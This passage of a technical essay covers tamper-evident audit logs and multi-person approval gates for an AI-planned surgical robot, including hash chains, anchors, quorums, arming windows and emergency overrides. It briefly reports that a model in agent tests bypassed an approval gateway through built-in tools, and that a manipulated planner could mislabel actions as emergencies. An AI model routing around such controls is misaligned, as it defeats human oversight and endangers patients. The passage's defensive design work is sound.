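Let $\text{record}(i)$ be the canonical encoding of entry $i$, and let $h(0)$ be a fixed starting value that everyone knows. The log computes

$$h(i) = H(h(i-1) \,\|\, \text{record}(i))$$

and stores the result with the entry. Each hash therefore depends on every earlier entry. The idea goes back to Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to time-stamp a digital document*, who wanted to prove when someone had created or last changed a file. One of their solutions was to link the hashes of successive documents in a list, so that nobody could later insert another document.

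For the coagulation request, the log might contain these four entries. A fifth would hold the generator's measurement.

| Entry | Record | Stored hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:42:05, planner requests 15 watts for at most 2 seconds | $h(1) = H(h(0) \,\|\, \text{record}(1))$ |
| 2 | 10:42:07, operating surgeon approves | $h(2) = H(h(1) \,\|\, \text{record}(2))$ |
| 3 | 10:42:26, assisting surgeon approves | $h(3) = H(h(2) \,\|\, \text{record}(3))$ |
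| 4 | 10:42:28, gate releases the current | $h(4) = H(h(3) \,\|\, \text{record}(4))$ |

Suppose the burn injures the duct. The operating surgeon approved the request two seconds after it appeared, hardly enough time to read it. A hospital administrator changes the time in entry 2 from 10:42:07 to 10:42:20 to make the approval look more careful. The surgeon's signature covers the action digest but not the time on the gate's clock, so it still verifies. The change breaks the chain unless the administrator also recalculates every later hash. In the table below, a prime marks a hash that the change altered.

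| What the administrator changes | What an auditor finds |
|---|---|
| The time in entry 2 | Entry 2 gives $h'(2)$, but the log contains $h(2)$ |
| The time in entry 2 and the stored hash of entry 2 | Entry 2 now matches, but entry 3 gives $h'(3)$ and the log contains $h(3)$ |
| The time in entry 2 and the stored hashes of entries 2, 3 and 4 | Every entry matches, and the log ends in $h'(4)$ instead of $h(4)$ |

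In the last case, only someone who kept a copy of $h(4)$ can detect the change. The administrator can't alter the log and still have it end in $h(4)$. Chepuri and Srivastava argue in their proof that this would take two different inputs with the same hash, which are infeasible to find.

Kodathala's verification software reports the first break in the chain and its type: a missing position, a wrong link to the previous entry, or a record that doesn't match its own hash. This shows an investigator where to look, but not who made the change or what the entry originally contained. The investigator needs a backup to recover the original entry.

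### Events that never reach the log

A consistent chain can still be incomplete. If someone connected a second switch to the generator, current could flow without creating an entry. Kodathala saw the same problem in software, in tests with two programs for running AI agents. When the programs' built-in tools remained enabled, the model used them to carry out the sensitive action without contacting the gateway. Chepuri and Srivastava likewise say their proof assumes a trustworthy gate that creates the records correctly.

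Hashing can't reveal an event that was never recorded, so investigators need evidence from a source that the gate doesn't control, such as the generator's own count of activations. If the generator counted five burns and the log contains four releases, one burn bypassed the gate or its entry is missing. The gate should also write the release entry before it enables the current, for the same reason that it first marks the request number as used.

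Receipts can reveal that an approval is missing from the log. For every message it accepts, Kodathala's gateway gives the user a QR code that contains identifiers and an authentication code. In tests of eight ways of handling the image, such as compression, screenshots and cropping, the QR codes still verified 94 percent of the time on average. A surgeon who kept such a receipt could show that the hospital's log lacked the matching entry, although checking the code requires a secret key.

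### Deleted endings and rewritten logs

If the administrator deletes entry 4, entries 1 to 3 still form a valid chain. An auditor would conclude that two surgeons approved a burn and that the gate never released it. A signed head makes this deletion detectable. It is a short statement of the log's length, its latest hash and the time, which the log signs and sends to other people. If the assisting surgeon's device holds a signed head for four entries and the hospital later produces only three, the hospital has to explain the difference. The signature also protects the hospital, because nobody else can forge a head to falsely accuse it of deleting entries.

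An administrator who controls the log's signing key can replace the whole log and sign the new version. The defence is to give a copy of the latest hash, called an anchor, to a party who doesn't control the log. Kodathala suggests keeping the anchor in storage that prevents deletion, or in a public log. The anchor reveals almost nothing about the patient because it is only a hash.

This is also an old idea. Haber and Stornetta explain in *Cryptographically Secure Digital Time-Stamping to Support Trust Management* that their scheme's security depends on one-way hash functions and on certain hash values remaining reliably available. Their company, Surety, printed hashes in the New York Times, where nobody could alter every copy. In a mailing-list message, May (1994) quotes the operators of a time-stamping service, who planned to close a tree of hashes more than once a minute and make the top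 hash widely available.

The interval between anchors determines how much history someone can alter unnoticed. If the hospital sends a hash to a regulator every ten minutes, the administrator has up to ten minutes to rewrite the newest entries. Chepuri and Srivastava suggest anchoring after every privileged action in high-risk settings, and at the end of each mission in a low-risk simulator. A surgical log could send $h(4)$ as soon as the gate releases the current. The gate should not wait for the regulator's reply before releasing it, because a network fault would then leave the vessel bleeding.

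### Showing different logs to different people

The hospital could also keep two valid logs, showing a regulator the one with the surgeon's hurried approval and giving the family's lawyers the altered one. Each log would pass every check on its own and could have its own signed head. This is called equivocation. The regulator and the lawyers can detect it by comparing heads, since two signed heads with the same length but different hashes prove that the hospital signed two histories.

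Comparing complete logs would reveal other patients' operations. A Merkle tree lets the hospital prove that one entry belongs to the log without revealing the rest. For the four entries above, the log first hashes each record to get $m_1$ to $m_4$, then combines the hashes in pairs:

$$m_{12} = H(m_1 \,\|\, m_2), \qquad m_{34} = H(m_3 \,\|\, m_4), \qquad R = H(m_{12} \,\|\, m_{34}).$$

The final hash $R$ is the root, which the hospital signs and anchors. To prove that entry 2 belongs to the log, the hospital provides the entry, $m_1$ and $m_{34}$. The lawyers compute $m_2$ from the entry, combine it with $m_1$ and then with $m_{34}$, and check that they get $R$. For a log of a million entries, the proof takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. The proof shows only that an entry is present, so the hospital could still leave a refusal out of what it discloses. An auditor who wants the full history of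 a request also needs the neighbouring entries.

Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs for website certificates, uses Merkle trees at a much larger scale. Its logs also provide consistency proofs, which show that today's log still contains all of yesterday's entries in the same order. *TrackOne VTL* (2026), an Internet-Draft on anchoring device measurements, calls Certificate Transparency a useful analogy for publishing and auditing records, but defines its own format for local records.

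Replication goes further, because it can prevent a second version from gaining acceptance in the first place. Several parties each keep a copy of the log, and an entry counts only after enough of them have signed its hash for a particular position. In *Governed Caste Reassignment in Heterogeneous Swarms*, a group of $N$ members that tolerates $f$ dishonest ones requires

$$q = \left\lceil \frac{N+f+1}{2} \right\rceil$$

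signatures. If a hospital, a manufacturer, an insurer and a regulator each kept a copy, they could tolerate one dishonest member, and each entry would need three signatures. Any two groups of three have at least two members in common, and at least one of those is honest. An honest member signs only one hash for each position, so two versions of entry 2 can't both collect three signatures. If a dishonest member signs both versions, the two signatures together prove the dishonesty.

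The paper tests this with 10, 50 and 100 members, each a separate program on the same computer, and one of them dishonest. The honest programs always agreed on one log and detected the double signing. The median time to add an entry was 4.1 milliseconds with 10 members and 110.4 with 100, partly because the test software was not optimised. Each program kept its list of signed positions only in working memory, so it could sign a conflicting entry after a restart. The test didn't involve physical robots or separate sites.

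Lopes and colleagues used a blockchain, a more complex kind of replication shared by parties who may not trust one another, to record and control a robot arm that moved ping-pong balls. They list the ledger's growth and the time needed to validate entries as limitations. A surgical log with a few known parties doesn't need most of a blockchain's mechanisms.

### Shared secrets and public keys

Anyone who can edit the log file can also recalculate an ordinary hash chain, so a designer can use a secret key to compute the chain. HMAC is a standard way to combine a message with a secret key to produce a short authentication code. Someone who edits the file without the key can't produce valid codes for the altered entries.

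RCAN uses this method, and its *Protocol History* lists the HMAC-linked records under version 1.2, from November 2025. According to *Physical AI Safety*, also from RCAN, each record includes the person or system that gave the command, the robot's address, the time, the outcome, the AI model and its confidence, and the SHA-256 hash of the previous record. *Physical AI Safety* claims that a change by any party, including the operator, is detectable.

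That claim is too strong for the chain on its own. The sample code in RCAN's *v1.2 — Whole Solution Release* computes the chain's HMAC codes from a single secret, which the program that writes the records must hold. An operator who controls that program can change a record and recalculate all the later codes. The family's expert would need the secret to check the codes, and could then forge records too. Only people who have the secret can verify the HMAC codes, although RCAN's home page says that anyone can verify the records without a central server.

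RCAN separately signs each message with the robot's private key, using the post-quantum signature scheme ML-DSA-65. Outsiders can check these signatures with the public key, but an operator who controls the private key could sign altered messages, and the signature identifies the robot rather than the surgeon. The audit record also contains a watermark token, which RCAN's *AI Output Watermarking* computes with HMAC, using the robot's private signing key as the secret. An outsider would need that key to check the token, and could then sign messages as the robot.

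With public-key signatures, an auditor can check the record without being able to forge it. In the swarm paper's design, the operator signs a list of everyone's public keys and a Merkle root for each period. The auditor starts with the operator's public key and uses it to check the list, the chain and each signature. In a test, the auditor rejected a log after the researchers changed one byte of a stored record. But the operator signs both the approvals and the roots, so a dishonest operator could sign a new version of the history. Another party should therefore hold the roots as well.

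Speed is a weak reason to prefer HMAC for this purpose, since the swarm researchers' software created or checked an Ed25519 signature in less than 0.1 milliseconds. Kodathala, whose gateway uses HMAC to authenticate users' messages, acknowledges that HMAC can't prove to a third party who sent a message.

HMAC can still protect old entries from a later intruder. In a scheme that Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey published in the late 1990s, the logging computer replaces its secret with a hash of that secret after each entry, then erases the old one. An intruder who breaks in after entry 3 can't recover the secrets for entries 1 to 3, and so can't rewrite those entries undetected. A trusted party keeps the first secret, which lets it check the whole log but would also let it forge the log.

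### A ledger on a laboratory robot

The log closest to everyday use was kept for a chemistry robot. In *La Agente Óptima*, Möller, Bai and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent plan experiments for RoboChem-Flex, a robot that mixes chemicals and runs reactions in a flow reactor. The agent sent its requests through RoBridge, a program that checks each one and keeps a hash-chained ledger. In a five-day campaign of 23 experiments, the agent raised the yield from 30 to 59 percent.

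The agent can't see whether the vial in a particular holder contains the right chemical. RoBridge therefore requires a named technician to inspect the vials and certify the layout before any chemistry starts. The technician logs in at the robot's own computer with a name and PIN, compares the real vials with the requested layout and corrects the list. The agent can't certify the layout remotely. Only one person gives this approval, and it covers the physical setup rather than each action.

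Every change to the robot's recorded state passes through one part of the program, which saves the new state and adds a ledger entry in the same operation. Each entry includes the person or system responsible, the action and its details, the time, and hashes of the robot's complete state before and after the change. RoBridge records the actions it takes by itself, such as restarting a campaign after a fault, under a separate system identity. The entries are plain text, so people can read them without the original software. RoBridge can also check the chain and report the first broken entry.

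The two state hashes can reveal some missing events. If the "after" hash of one entry differs from the "before" hash of the next, something changed the state without adding an entry. The hashes cover only the robot state that the software tracks, so they wouldn't reveal that someone had swapped two vials by hand.

Möller and colleagues say the ledger can show whether anyone has altered the record. It would reveal an edit to one line, but a person with full control of the robot's computer could recalculate the chain to hide the change unless someone had kept an earlier hash elsewhere. A PIN is also weaker evidence than a signature. The computer checks the PIN and then records that the technician certified the layout, so a compromised computer could record the same thing without the technician. Adapting the ledger for surgery would require adding approvers' signatures and storing hashes outside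 the robot's computer.

### Clocks and lost connections

The approvers' devices, the gate and the generator all have their own clocks. Suppose the generator's clock is three seconds slow. The gate releases the current at 10:42:28, but the generator logs the start of the current as 10:42:25, one second before the assisting surgeon approved. An investigator could wrongly conclude that the instrument fired on one approval.

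Zhang and colleagues address this by recording each device's own time, the reading of a second clock that only moves forward, and a link from each event to the event that caused it. The log also records how much the clocks differ and how quickly they drift apart. The investigator could then add three seconds to the generator's time and see that the generator's report refers to the release in entry 4. Zhang and colleagues caution that the order in which messages arrive can't by itself establish cause and effect across devices. The order of entries in a hash chain has the same limitation, because it shows only the order in which the gate wrote them.

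An outside anchor also limits how far someone can deliberately misdate entries. If a regulator receives $h(4)$ at 10:43, the four entries must have existed by then. To show that an entry isn't older than it appears, the log can include a recent value that nobody could have predicted, such as the regulator's signed reply to the previous anchor. Haber and Stornetta designed their time-stamping procedures to prevent both kinds of false date, even if the time-stamping service colludes.

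Anchors require a connection, which some robots don't have. *PALA-1* (Verteletskyi, 2026), an Internet-Draft, describes a compact log format for robots and AI systems with modest hardware and no access to an outside witness. Anyone can check its hash chain without a key, and the format separates permission to verify the log from permission to read it. But without an outside copy of the latest hash, a person who controls the robot can still replace the whole log.

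When an operating theatre loses its network connection, each approver's device can serve as a witness by signing the log's latest hash along with the action digest and keeping a copy. To rewrite earlier entries, the administrator would need new signatures from the surgeons or would have to remove their approvals too. When the connection returns, the gate sends the latest hash to the outside party. Entries made offline have weaker protection until then, and the log should mark when the connection failed and resumed.

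### Erasing patient data

Deleting an entry breaks the chain, yet a hospital may have to delete a patient's data because a retention period has ended or the patient has a legal right to erasure. The usual solution is to keep personal details outside the chain and put only hashes in it. Lopes and colleagues stored camera images in a database and put only an identifier and a hash of each image in the blockchain, though their aim was to limit the blockchain's size.

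Kodathala encrypts the sensitive content of each entry and calculates the chain from a digest of that content. When the retention period ends, the software erases the encrypted content, keeps the rest of the entry and logs the erasure as a new event. The chain still passes verification because the digest hasn't changed. The hospital would also have to erase its backups of the encrypted content or destroy the encryption key.

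A digest can reveal personal data if the original was easy to guess. There are only 100 million possible eight-digit patient numbers, and an ordinary computer can hash them all within minutes and look for a match. The log should therefore hash each personal detail together with a long random value, and erase that value along with the data. The action request already contains a random request number, which protects the action digest in the same way if the hospital eventually erases every copy of the number. The gate needs to store used numbers only until the requests expire, but the hospital also has to delete them from its archives.

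Erasure also removes much of the evidence. The surgeons' signatures remain valid for the digest, but nobody can show that the digest came from a request for 15 watts near the bile duct. The hospital should therefore decide how long to keep the full request before it starts using the log, taking into account how late an injury might appear and how long a patient has to complain.

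## The case for one accountable operator

A patient may bleed while the team collects signatures. Opponents of the requirement argue that the surgeon alone should decide when to apply the current, because the surgeon sees the tissue, controls the instrument and is accountable for the result. Others could advise, and anyone could stop the machine, but the surgeon would not need anyone's agreement to start it.

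In a da Vinci operation, the surgeon sits at a console with a three-dimensional picture. The assistant stands beside the patient without that display, holding tissue back, placing staples and suctioning fluid by hand. Yip and Das describe this difference as a reason to automate some of the assistant's work. It also makes the assistant a poor second approver. During a bleed, the assistant may be holding the suction tube that keeps the vessel visible, and would have to put it down to sign.

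A supervisor at a second screen has free hands but may lack the depth view or the training to judge a burn so close to the duct. Cho, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Mini-review on human-centered assurance in robot-assisted orthopedics and neurosurgery*, describe tests in which people judged from a display how well a flat image lined up with a three-dimensional scan. They could tell larger errors from smaller ones better than chance, but not well enough to verify the alignment reliably. A surgeon using the same display would have the same difficulty, so the result counts against anyone approving from a screen.

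Approval also takes attention away from the patient, because a surgeon reading a form is not looking at the vessel. If a robot proposed 30 burns in an operation, and two people each spent ten seconds reading and signing every request, the approvals would take ten minutes of the team's combined attention.

### How surgeons switch on the current

The surgeon uses the foot pedal in keyhole operations such as gallbladder removal, according to *Preparation for Electrosurgery* by the Association of periOperative Registered Nurses (AORN), an American body for operating-room nurses.

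Sometimes another member of the team activates the instrument. The Association of Surgical Assistants' *Position Statement on Intraoperative Activation of Power Equipment and Electrosurgery* (2019) holds that a certified first assistant is competent to do so under the surgeon's direction, subject to state law and hospital policy. The Association of Surgical Technologists' statement of the same title says much the same of surgical technologists. Each association represents the people whose duties it describes. The surgeon is still the only decision-maker, because the assistant acts on the surgeon's authority, whereas an approver in a quorum decides independently and can refuse.

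When only one person decides, the equipment has to catch many of that person's mistakes. The table gives some of the rules for this from IEC 60601-2-2, the international standard for high-frequency surgical equipment, as they appear in the Indian version, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Medical Electrical Equipment* (2024).

| Hazard | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Someone brushes against the pedal | The pedal needs a force of at least 10 newtons, roughly the weight of a one-kilogram object |
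| Fluid gets into the pedal | In a test under 15 centimetres of salt water, the switch must register "off" after each of 50 presses |
| The operator chooses the wrong mode | On a double pedal, the left side cuts and the right side coagulates |
| Nobody notices that the current is on | The generator sounds a tone whenever an output is live, even because of a fault, and nobody can turn the tone down below 40 decibels |
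| The mains supply fails and returns | The power at a given setting may rise by at most 20 percent, and the mode may change only to standby |
| A component fails and the power rises | An alarm, an interlock or both must signal or prevent a significant increase |

The last rule sets numerical limits. Suppose a surgeon sets a generator rated at 100 watts to 15 watts. In normal use, the actual power may differ from the expected value by up to 20 percent, which allows 12 to 18 watts if the expected value is 15. After a single fault, it may reach twice the setting, or 30 watts. The same fault could produce 30 watts even if two approvers had signed for 15, so the generator's own limits matter just as much under a quorum.

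A known weakness of the pedal is that someone can press it by mistake. AORN's *Guideline for Electrosurgery* (2015) cites a report that unintentional activation caused 56 percent of injuries away from the intended site. AORN's *Guideline for Electrosurgical Safety* (2020) still lists inadvertent activation among the causes of burns, along with failed insulation and heat that spreads beyond the target. The 56 percent is a share of injuries, so it doesn't show how often people press the pedal by mistake.

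A quorum would prevent many of these burns, because pressing the pedal without an approved request would do nothing. But one person can get similar protection by arming the instrument with one control and firing it with another. The interlocks in Yee and colleagues' rabbit trial, for example, did not require a second person.

For a robot that plans its own burns, a single-operator design could use a pedal that the surgeon must hold down. The planner would propose the burn and position the forceps, and the surgeon would look and then press the pedal. The current would stop when the surgeon released the pedal or after two seconds, whichever came first. Cho and colleagues report that surgical robots with AI components already work similarly, since the surgeon usually has to turn the AI's suggestion into a robot command. They expect surgeons to supervise more and steer less as autonomy grows,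 and argue that surgeons will then need controls that respond quickly without disrupting the work.

Software can also keep the instrument out of a forbidden zone, such as a 4-millimetre margin around the bile duct. These boundaries work only if the robot's map matches the patient's anatomy. Cho and colleagues cite an automatic check of that match that failed in more than 6 percent of cases, even in the application its developers designed it for, so the surgeon still has to look before pressing.

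### Computer time and human time

The cryptography adds almost nothing to the delay. *Governed Caste Reassignment in Heterogeneous Swarms* reports about 0.03 milliseconds to create an Ed25519 signature and 0.09 milliseconds to check one on its test computer. Two signatures and two checks, done one after another, would take

$$2 \times 0.03 + 2 \times 0.09 = 0.24 \text{ milliseconds}.$$

For slower robot hardware, the paper assumes 0.18 and 0.32 milliseconds, which brings the total to 1 millisecond.

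The same paper sets the operator's median round trip at 85 milliseconds. This is a simulation input meant to represent a separate workstation, and the researchers did not time anyone. People need about 200 milliseconds just to press a button when a light comes on, so 85 milliseconds can't include reading a request.

Chepuri and Srivastava expect the human delay to be longer than the computer delay but haven't measured it. They propose timing the two separately, using either a small user study or a scripted approval service for the human delay. A script answers after whatever delay its programmer chose, so only the user study would show how long supervisors take. For physical robots, they also recommend reporting the 95th and 99th percentiles of the decision time, because a short average can hide rare long pauses. One such pause during a bleed could matter more than the average over a whole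 operation.

Waiting for another operator to read and sign a request takes seconds, and the wait varies from one request to the next. The delay in remote surgery can be short and steady enough for a surgeon to adapt to it while keeping continuous control. In 2001, surgeons in New York removed the gallbladder of a patient in Strasbourg over a link with an average delay of about 155 milliseconds.

### One bleeding vessel under both rules

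The timeline below compares the two rules for the vessel near the bile duct. All the human times are assumptions. The surgeon needs two seconds to check the forceps and press the pedal, or six seconds to read the request and sign it. The assistant needs three seconds to free a hand, six to read and two to sign. The supervisor is away from the screen.

| Seconds after bleeding starts | One operator | 2-of-3 |
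|---|---|---|
| 4 | The forceps close on the vessel and the planner proposes a two-second burn | The same, and the request reaches the approvers' devices |
| 6 | The surgeon presses the pedal and the current starts | The surgeon is reading, and the assistant is freeing a hand |
| 8 | The current stops | The assistant is reading |
| 10 | | The surgeon signs |
| 15 | | The assistant signs, and the gate releases the current |
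| 17 | | The current stops |

The quorum adds nine seconds. The computers take only 0.24 milliseconds of the 11 seconds between the request and the release, so faster cryptography wouldn't noticeably shorten the wait.

If the vessel loses one millilitre a second, the patient loses another nine millilitres, which is not dangerous in itself. The greater risk is that the blood hides the duct. The forceps may also slip. The gate's final check then fails at 15 seconds, and the planner has to submit a new request. If that request appears two seconds later and the assistant's hand is still free, the assistant signs at 25 seconds and the burn ends at 27.

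Staffing changes the result considerably. A 2-of-3 gate waits for the second-fastest approver, so if the supervisor had been watching and signed within five seconds, the gate would have released the current when the surgeon signed at 10 seconds. The burn would have ended at 12 seconds, only four seconds later than under one operator. A 3-of-3 gate would still have waited for the assistant.

The comparison also assumes that the burn is correct. If the forceps had caught the duct, the single operator would have injured it at 6 seconds, while waiting for the quorum would have given the team nine more seconds to notice. The value of those seconds depends on whether second checkers find such errors.

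### Dangerous actions that can wait

Supporters of a quorum can reply that many irreversible actions aren't urgent. In gallbladder removal, for example, the surgeon clips and cuts the cystic duct, the short tube that joins the gallbladder to the common bile duct. Cutting the wrong tube causes a serious injury. If the patient is stable, a pause of 11 seconds, or even a minute, before the cut does little harm, and a second surgeon could use the time to look at the anatomy.

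Outside surgery, a warehouse robot can usually wait for permission to enter a restricted area, and a factory robot can wait until someone has permission to disable its safety interlock. Chepuri and Srivastava give both as examples of actions that need more than one approval.

Even when a vessel is bleeding, the surgeon may be able to slow the loss by pressing on it with a grasper or gauze, which gives the second approver time to read. This doesn't work for every vessel, and it occupies an instrument. The team might also have approved limits for such burns before the operation.

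If the planner could decide which actions are urgent enough to skip the quorum, a mistaken or manipulated planner could label every burn an emergency. The hospital should therefore set the categories in its policy, and the gate should classify each action from the signed request. In Chepuri and Srivastava's design, the planner can't lower an action's risk class by describing it differently.

### Stopping without a quorum

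Stopping the current should never need more than one person, because a wrong start can do more harm than a wrong refusal. If stopping took two signatures, a nurse who saw the forceps close on the duct would have to persuade someone else while the tissue burned.

Suppose each of three people independently has a 60 percent chance of noticing the mistake in time. If any one of them can stop the current, the chance that someone does is

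$$1 - 0.4^3 = 0.936,$$

or about 94 percent. If two of them have to act, it falls to 65 percent. People looking at the same misleading picture will often miss the same thing, so the real chances may be lower, but the rule that lets anyone stop still can't do worse.

The stop control shouldn't require a signature either, since unlocking a key takes time and the person who sees the danger may not be on the roster. The simplest design is a large button that opens the relay between the gate and the generator. The button has to work even if the gate's software has crashed, and the log can record the event afterwards.

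*Governed Caste Reassignment in Heterogeneous Swarms* only partly follows this principle. A robot can move to a less privileged role without the human operator's signature, but it needs acknowledgements from other robots, seven in a group of ten. Collecting them took a median of 6 milliseconds in the simulation, but a robot that had lost its radio link couldn't collect them. The paper covers role changes and excludes real-time safety control, so a robot builder would need a separate stop that works locally.

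A designer also has to decide what the button stops. Cutting the current is almost always safe, but freezing the arms could leave the forceps clamped on the duct. The surgeon should still be able to open the jaws after a stop, which fits Chepuri and Srivastava's proposal to pre-authorise the release of dangerous force.

Restarting should be harder than stopping. On industrial machines, resetting an emergency stop must not by itself restart the machine, and the same rule suits the generator. When someone presses the emergency stop, the gate should cancel any unused approvals, because the situation has probably changed since the operators gave them. The planner then has to submit a new request.

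A robot that is easy to stop is also easier to disrupt. Chepuri and Srivastava describe attacks that use false warnings to keep a robot idle. In an operating theatre, only people in the room can press a physical stop button. If the robot also accepts stop messages over a network, an attacker could interrupt it repeatedly, so the surgeon needs an ordinary instrument that those messages can't disable.

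### Designing an emergency override

The following design for an emergency override is a proposal, and its numbers are illustrative.

To trigger the override, the surgeon lifts a guard, presses a switch and then holds down the pedal. Both controls are physical and connect directly to the gate, so the planner can't trigger the override by reporting an emergency. A key unlocked at the start of the operation identifies the surgeon, because entering a code during a bleed would waste the time the override is meant to save. The gate accepts the override only from someone on the roster for that patient.

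The override removes the need for a second approver but keeps the physical limits. The robot can use only the bipolar forceps, with the jaws closed, at no more than 15 watts and for no more than two seconds per press. The planner can't choose a new target during the override. If blood hides the duct and the software can't measure the 4-millimetre distance, the surgeon has to guide the forceps directly and judge the distance.

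The permission ends after 30 seconds or five burns, whichever comes first, and the surgeon must use the guarded switch again to renew it. An override without a limit could stay active for the rest of the operation if everyone forgot about it.

A light and a sound alert the whole team when one person is acting alone, and the sound must differ from the existing tones. The Bureau of Indian Standards' version of the standard already requires that operators can distinguish the activation tone from the alarm for a poorly attached return pad, and it requires another tone when two outputs are live together. Anyone can still press the stop button during an override.

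The gate logs an override the same way as an ordinary release. If the gate has failed, the surgeon uses an ordinary instrument with a separate generator. AORN's 2026 guideline update advises teams to avoid using several generators at once where possible, and to label the accessories for each one if they can't. The team should therefore switch off the robot's generator before turning on the spare.

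Someone outside the surgical team reviews every override, for example by the end of the next working day. The reviewer compares the log with the video and the generator's measurements, and asks whether waiting would have done harm and why the other approvers didn't respond in time. The assistant can add a signed account, but it must not count as an approval, because it was signed after the burn. AORN's update recommends a quality plan for reporting, investigating and correcting adverse events and near misses with surgical energy devices, and a hospital could include override reviews in that plan.

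The override weakens the quorum's protection against one mistaken or coerced surgeon, who can now start the current alone. The alarm, the time limit and the review make misuse easier to notice, but they can't undo a burn. The hospital should also track how often teams use the override. If they need it in 40 of 100 operations, the quorum is too slow for that kind of burn, and the hospital should change the rule.

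## The case for approving limits in advance

If getting a quorum takes too long, a hospital could collect the signatures before any bleeding starts. Several people would approve a plan with set limits, such as sealing small vessels in one area at low power, and one surgeon or the robot would then act within those limits without asking again. The argument for this compromise is that a second person helps most when there is time to think, and that choosing the limits deserves more thought than each press of the pedal.

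Ganesan (2026), in *Agent Authenticator*, proposes a similar arrangement for software agents. A person signs a mandate that lists the services an AI agent may use, the actions it may take and when the mandate expires. The mandate is enough for routine work, but certain listed actions, such as publishing a software package, need a fresh approval. If the agent passes work to another agent, the second agent's mandate can only be narrower than the first. Only one person signs, and Ganesan has not built a full implementation.

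The signed task description in Chepuri and Srivastava's AuthGuard-R is the closest equivalent for robots. It specifies the robot, the permitted actions, objects and regions, the numerical limits, the conditions that must hold and the expiry time. It can also cap how many times the robot performs a step.

### An arming window for coagulation

An arming window is a short period in which the surgeon may use an approved tool repeatedly, within fixed limits, without new approvals. Suppose the robot is about to separate the gallbladder from the liver, where small vessels often bleed. Before it starts, two of the three approvers sign the request below. Its numbers, like all surgical limits in this section, are illustrative and not clinical advice.

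| Limit | Illustrative value |
|---|---|
| Instrument | Robot 4, bipolar forceps with a stated serial number |
| Tissue region | The gallbladder bed outlined on a stored image, at least 4 millimetres from the bile duct |
| Maximum power | 15 watts |
| Maximum activation time | 2 seconds per burn, with at least 1 second between burns |
| Total energy | 300 joules |
| Expiry | 5 minutes after the second signature |
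| Operator | The operating surgeon, who presses the pedal for each burn |

The gate checks the signatures once, then compares every burn with the limits. A burn at 15 watts for 2 seconds delivers 30 joules, so 300 joules seems to allow ten. But the generator may run up to 20 percent high in normal use, so the gate has to set aside $15 \times 1.2 \times 2 = 36$ joules before each one. If $E_k$ is the measured energy of burn $k$, the gate releases burn $n$ only if

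$$\sum_{k=1}^{n-1} E_k + 36 \le 300.$$

If every burn measures 30 joules, the gate allows the ninth because $240 + 36 = 276$ and blocks the tenth because $270 + 36 = 306$. It blocks the burn before it starts because cutting the current halfway through might leave the vessel bleeding. A component fault could still double the power, so the gate should count the energy the generator measures instead of calculating it from the setting.

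Some events should pause the window and others should cancel it. If smoke from a burn cancelled it, the team would have to sign again every few seconds.

| Event | Effect |
|---|---|
| Smoke or blood hides the duct | Pause; cancel if the view does not return within 10 seconds |
| The forceps leave the region | Pause until they return |
| Someone changes the instrument or the generator's settings | Cancel |
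| The generator reports a fault or delivers more power than the limits allow | Cancel |
| The patient or the operating table moves | Cancel |
| Another surgeon takes over | Cancel |
| An approver withdraws, or anyone presses the stop button | Cancel |
| The gate restarts | Cancel, because the energy count may be wrong |

If a vessel inside the region bled, the surgeon could start the current 6 seconds after the bleeding began, as in the earlier timeline for one operator, instead of 15 seconds after. Thirty burns would require four windows. If two approvers each took 30 seconds to read and sign each window, approval would take a combined four minutes of their time, compared with ten minutes for signing every burn.

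In exchange, the second approver checks the plan but not the position of the forceps at each burn. If the surgeon mistakes the duct for a vessel and the robot's map contains the same error, one person can injure the duct within a valid window.

### One signature, two signatures or refusal

A hospital also needs a rule for which actions an arming window may cover. Chepuri and Srivastava give each action $a$ in state $s$ a risk score $\rho(a,s)$ and set the number of approvals by two thresholds:

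$$\text{approvals required} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \rho(a,s) < \tau_1 \\ 2 & \text{if } \tau_1 \le \rho(a,s) < \tau_2 \\ t & \text{if } \rho(a,s) \ge \tau_2. \end{cases}$$

In the paper's examples, driving along a public corridor may need one operator, entering a restricted area may need an operator and a supervisor, and handling hazardous material may need $t$ approvers out of $n$. The score depends on the type of action, place, object, force, privacy and current state, but each deployment must choose its own formula and thresholds. The rule itself never leads to refusal, although the gate separately rejects anything outside the signed task.

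Haklidir (2026), in *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems*, concentrates on whether an action can be undone. The paper's concern is that a person's consent loses its meaning as one robot passes a task to another. It rates irreversibility from 0 to 1 and divides actions into three tiers:

| Tier | Irreversibility | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1, reversible | Below 0.3 | Moving a cup, opening a door |
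| 2, partially reversible | From 0.3 to below 0.7 | Giving non-critical medication |
| 3, irreversible | 0.7 or more | Surgical incision, discarding items |

For the first two tiers, a combined score determines whether the robot must ask again. With the weights in Haklidir's hospital example, it is

$$\Gamma = 0.4I + 0.2T + 0.2D + 0.2A,$$

where $I$ is irreversibility, $T$ is the age of the consent as a fraction of eight hours, $D$ is the length of the delegation chain as a fraction of five, and $A$ is the ambiguity of the original consent. The robot asks again if $\Gamma$ exceeds 0.45. Giving oral medicine three hours after the patient agreed to "daily care" scores 0.495, so the robot asks. Moving a pillow scores 0.215, so it goes ahead.

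Tier 3 actions always need fresh human consent, whatever their score. Without that rule, a completely irreversible action could go ahead on clear, undelegated, hour-old consent, because it would score only $0.4 + 0.2 \times \tfrac{1}{8} = 0.425$. Haklidir says the weights and threshold still need calibration.

A burn belongs in tier 3, so under this rule the robot could not fire by itself even within an arming window. The window described above comes closer to meeting the rule because the surgeon makes a fresh decision at each press. But in Haklidir's medicine example the patient gives the fresh consent, which is impossible under anaesthesia. A surgical version would have to rely on the patient's earlier consent to the operation and on the surgeon's judgement during it.

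Irreversibility also differs from severity, since Haklidir's top tier includes both throwing away household items and cutting into a person. Neither scheme accounts for how long the team can safely wait. The proposed assignment below combines severity, reversibility and time.

| Action | Harm if wrong | Reversible? | Time available | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move the camera | Small | Yes | Seconds | One signature at the start of the operation |
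| Seal a small vessel in the gallbladder bed | Moderate | No | Seconds | Two signatures on an arming window, then the surgeon's pedal |
| Cut the cystic duct | Severe | No | Usually minutes | Two signatures on this cut |
| Burn within 4 millimetres of the bile duct | Severe | No | Seconds | Refusal, unless the surgeon uses the emergency override |
| Burn with an unidentified instrument | Unknown | No | Any | Refusal |

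When an action is both dangerous and urgent, the table still requires two signatures, but operators give them in advance. When the approvers would have too little information to judge an action, the table requires that it be refused, because a third uninformed signature wouldn't help.

### Lowering and raising the limits

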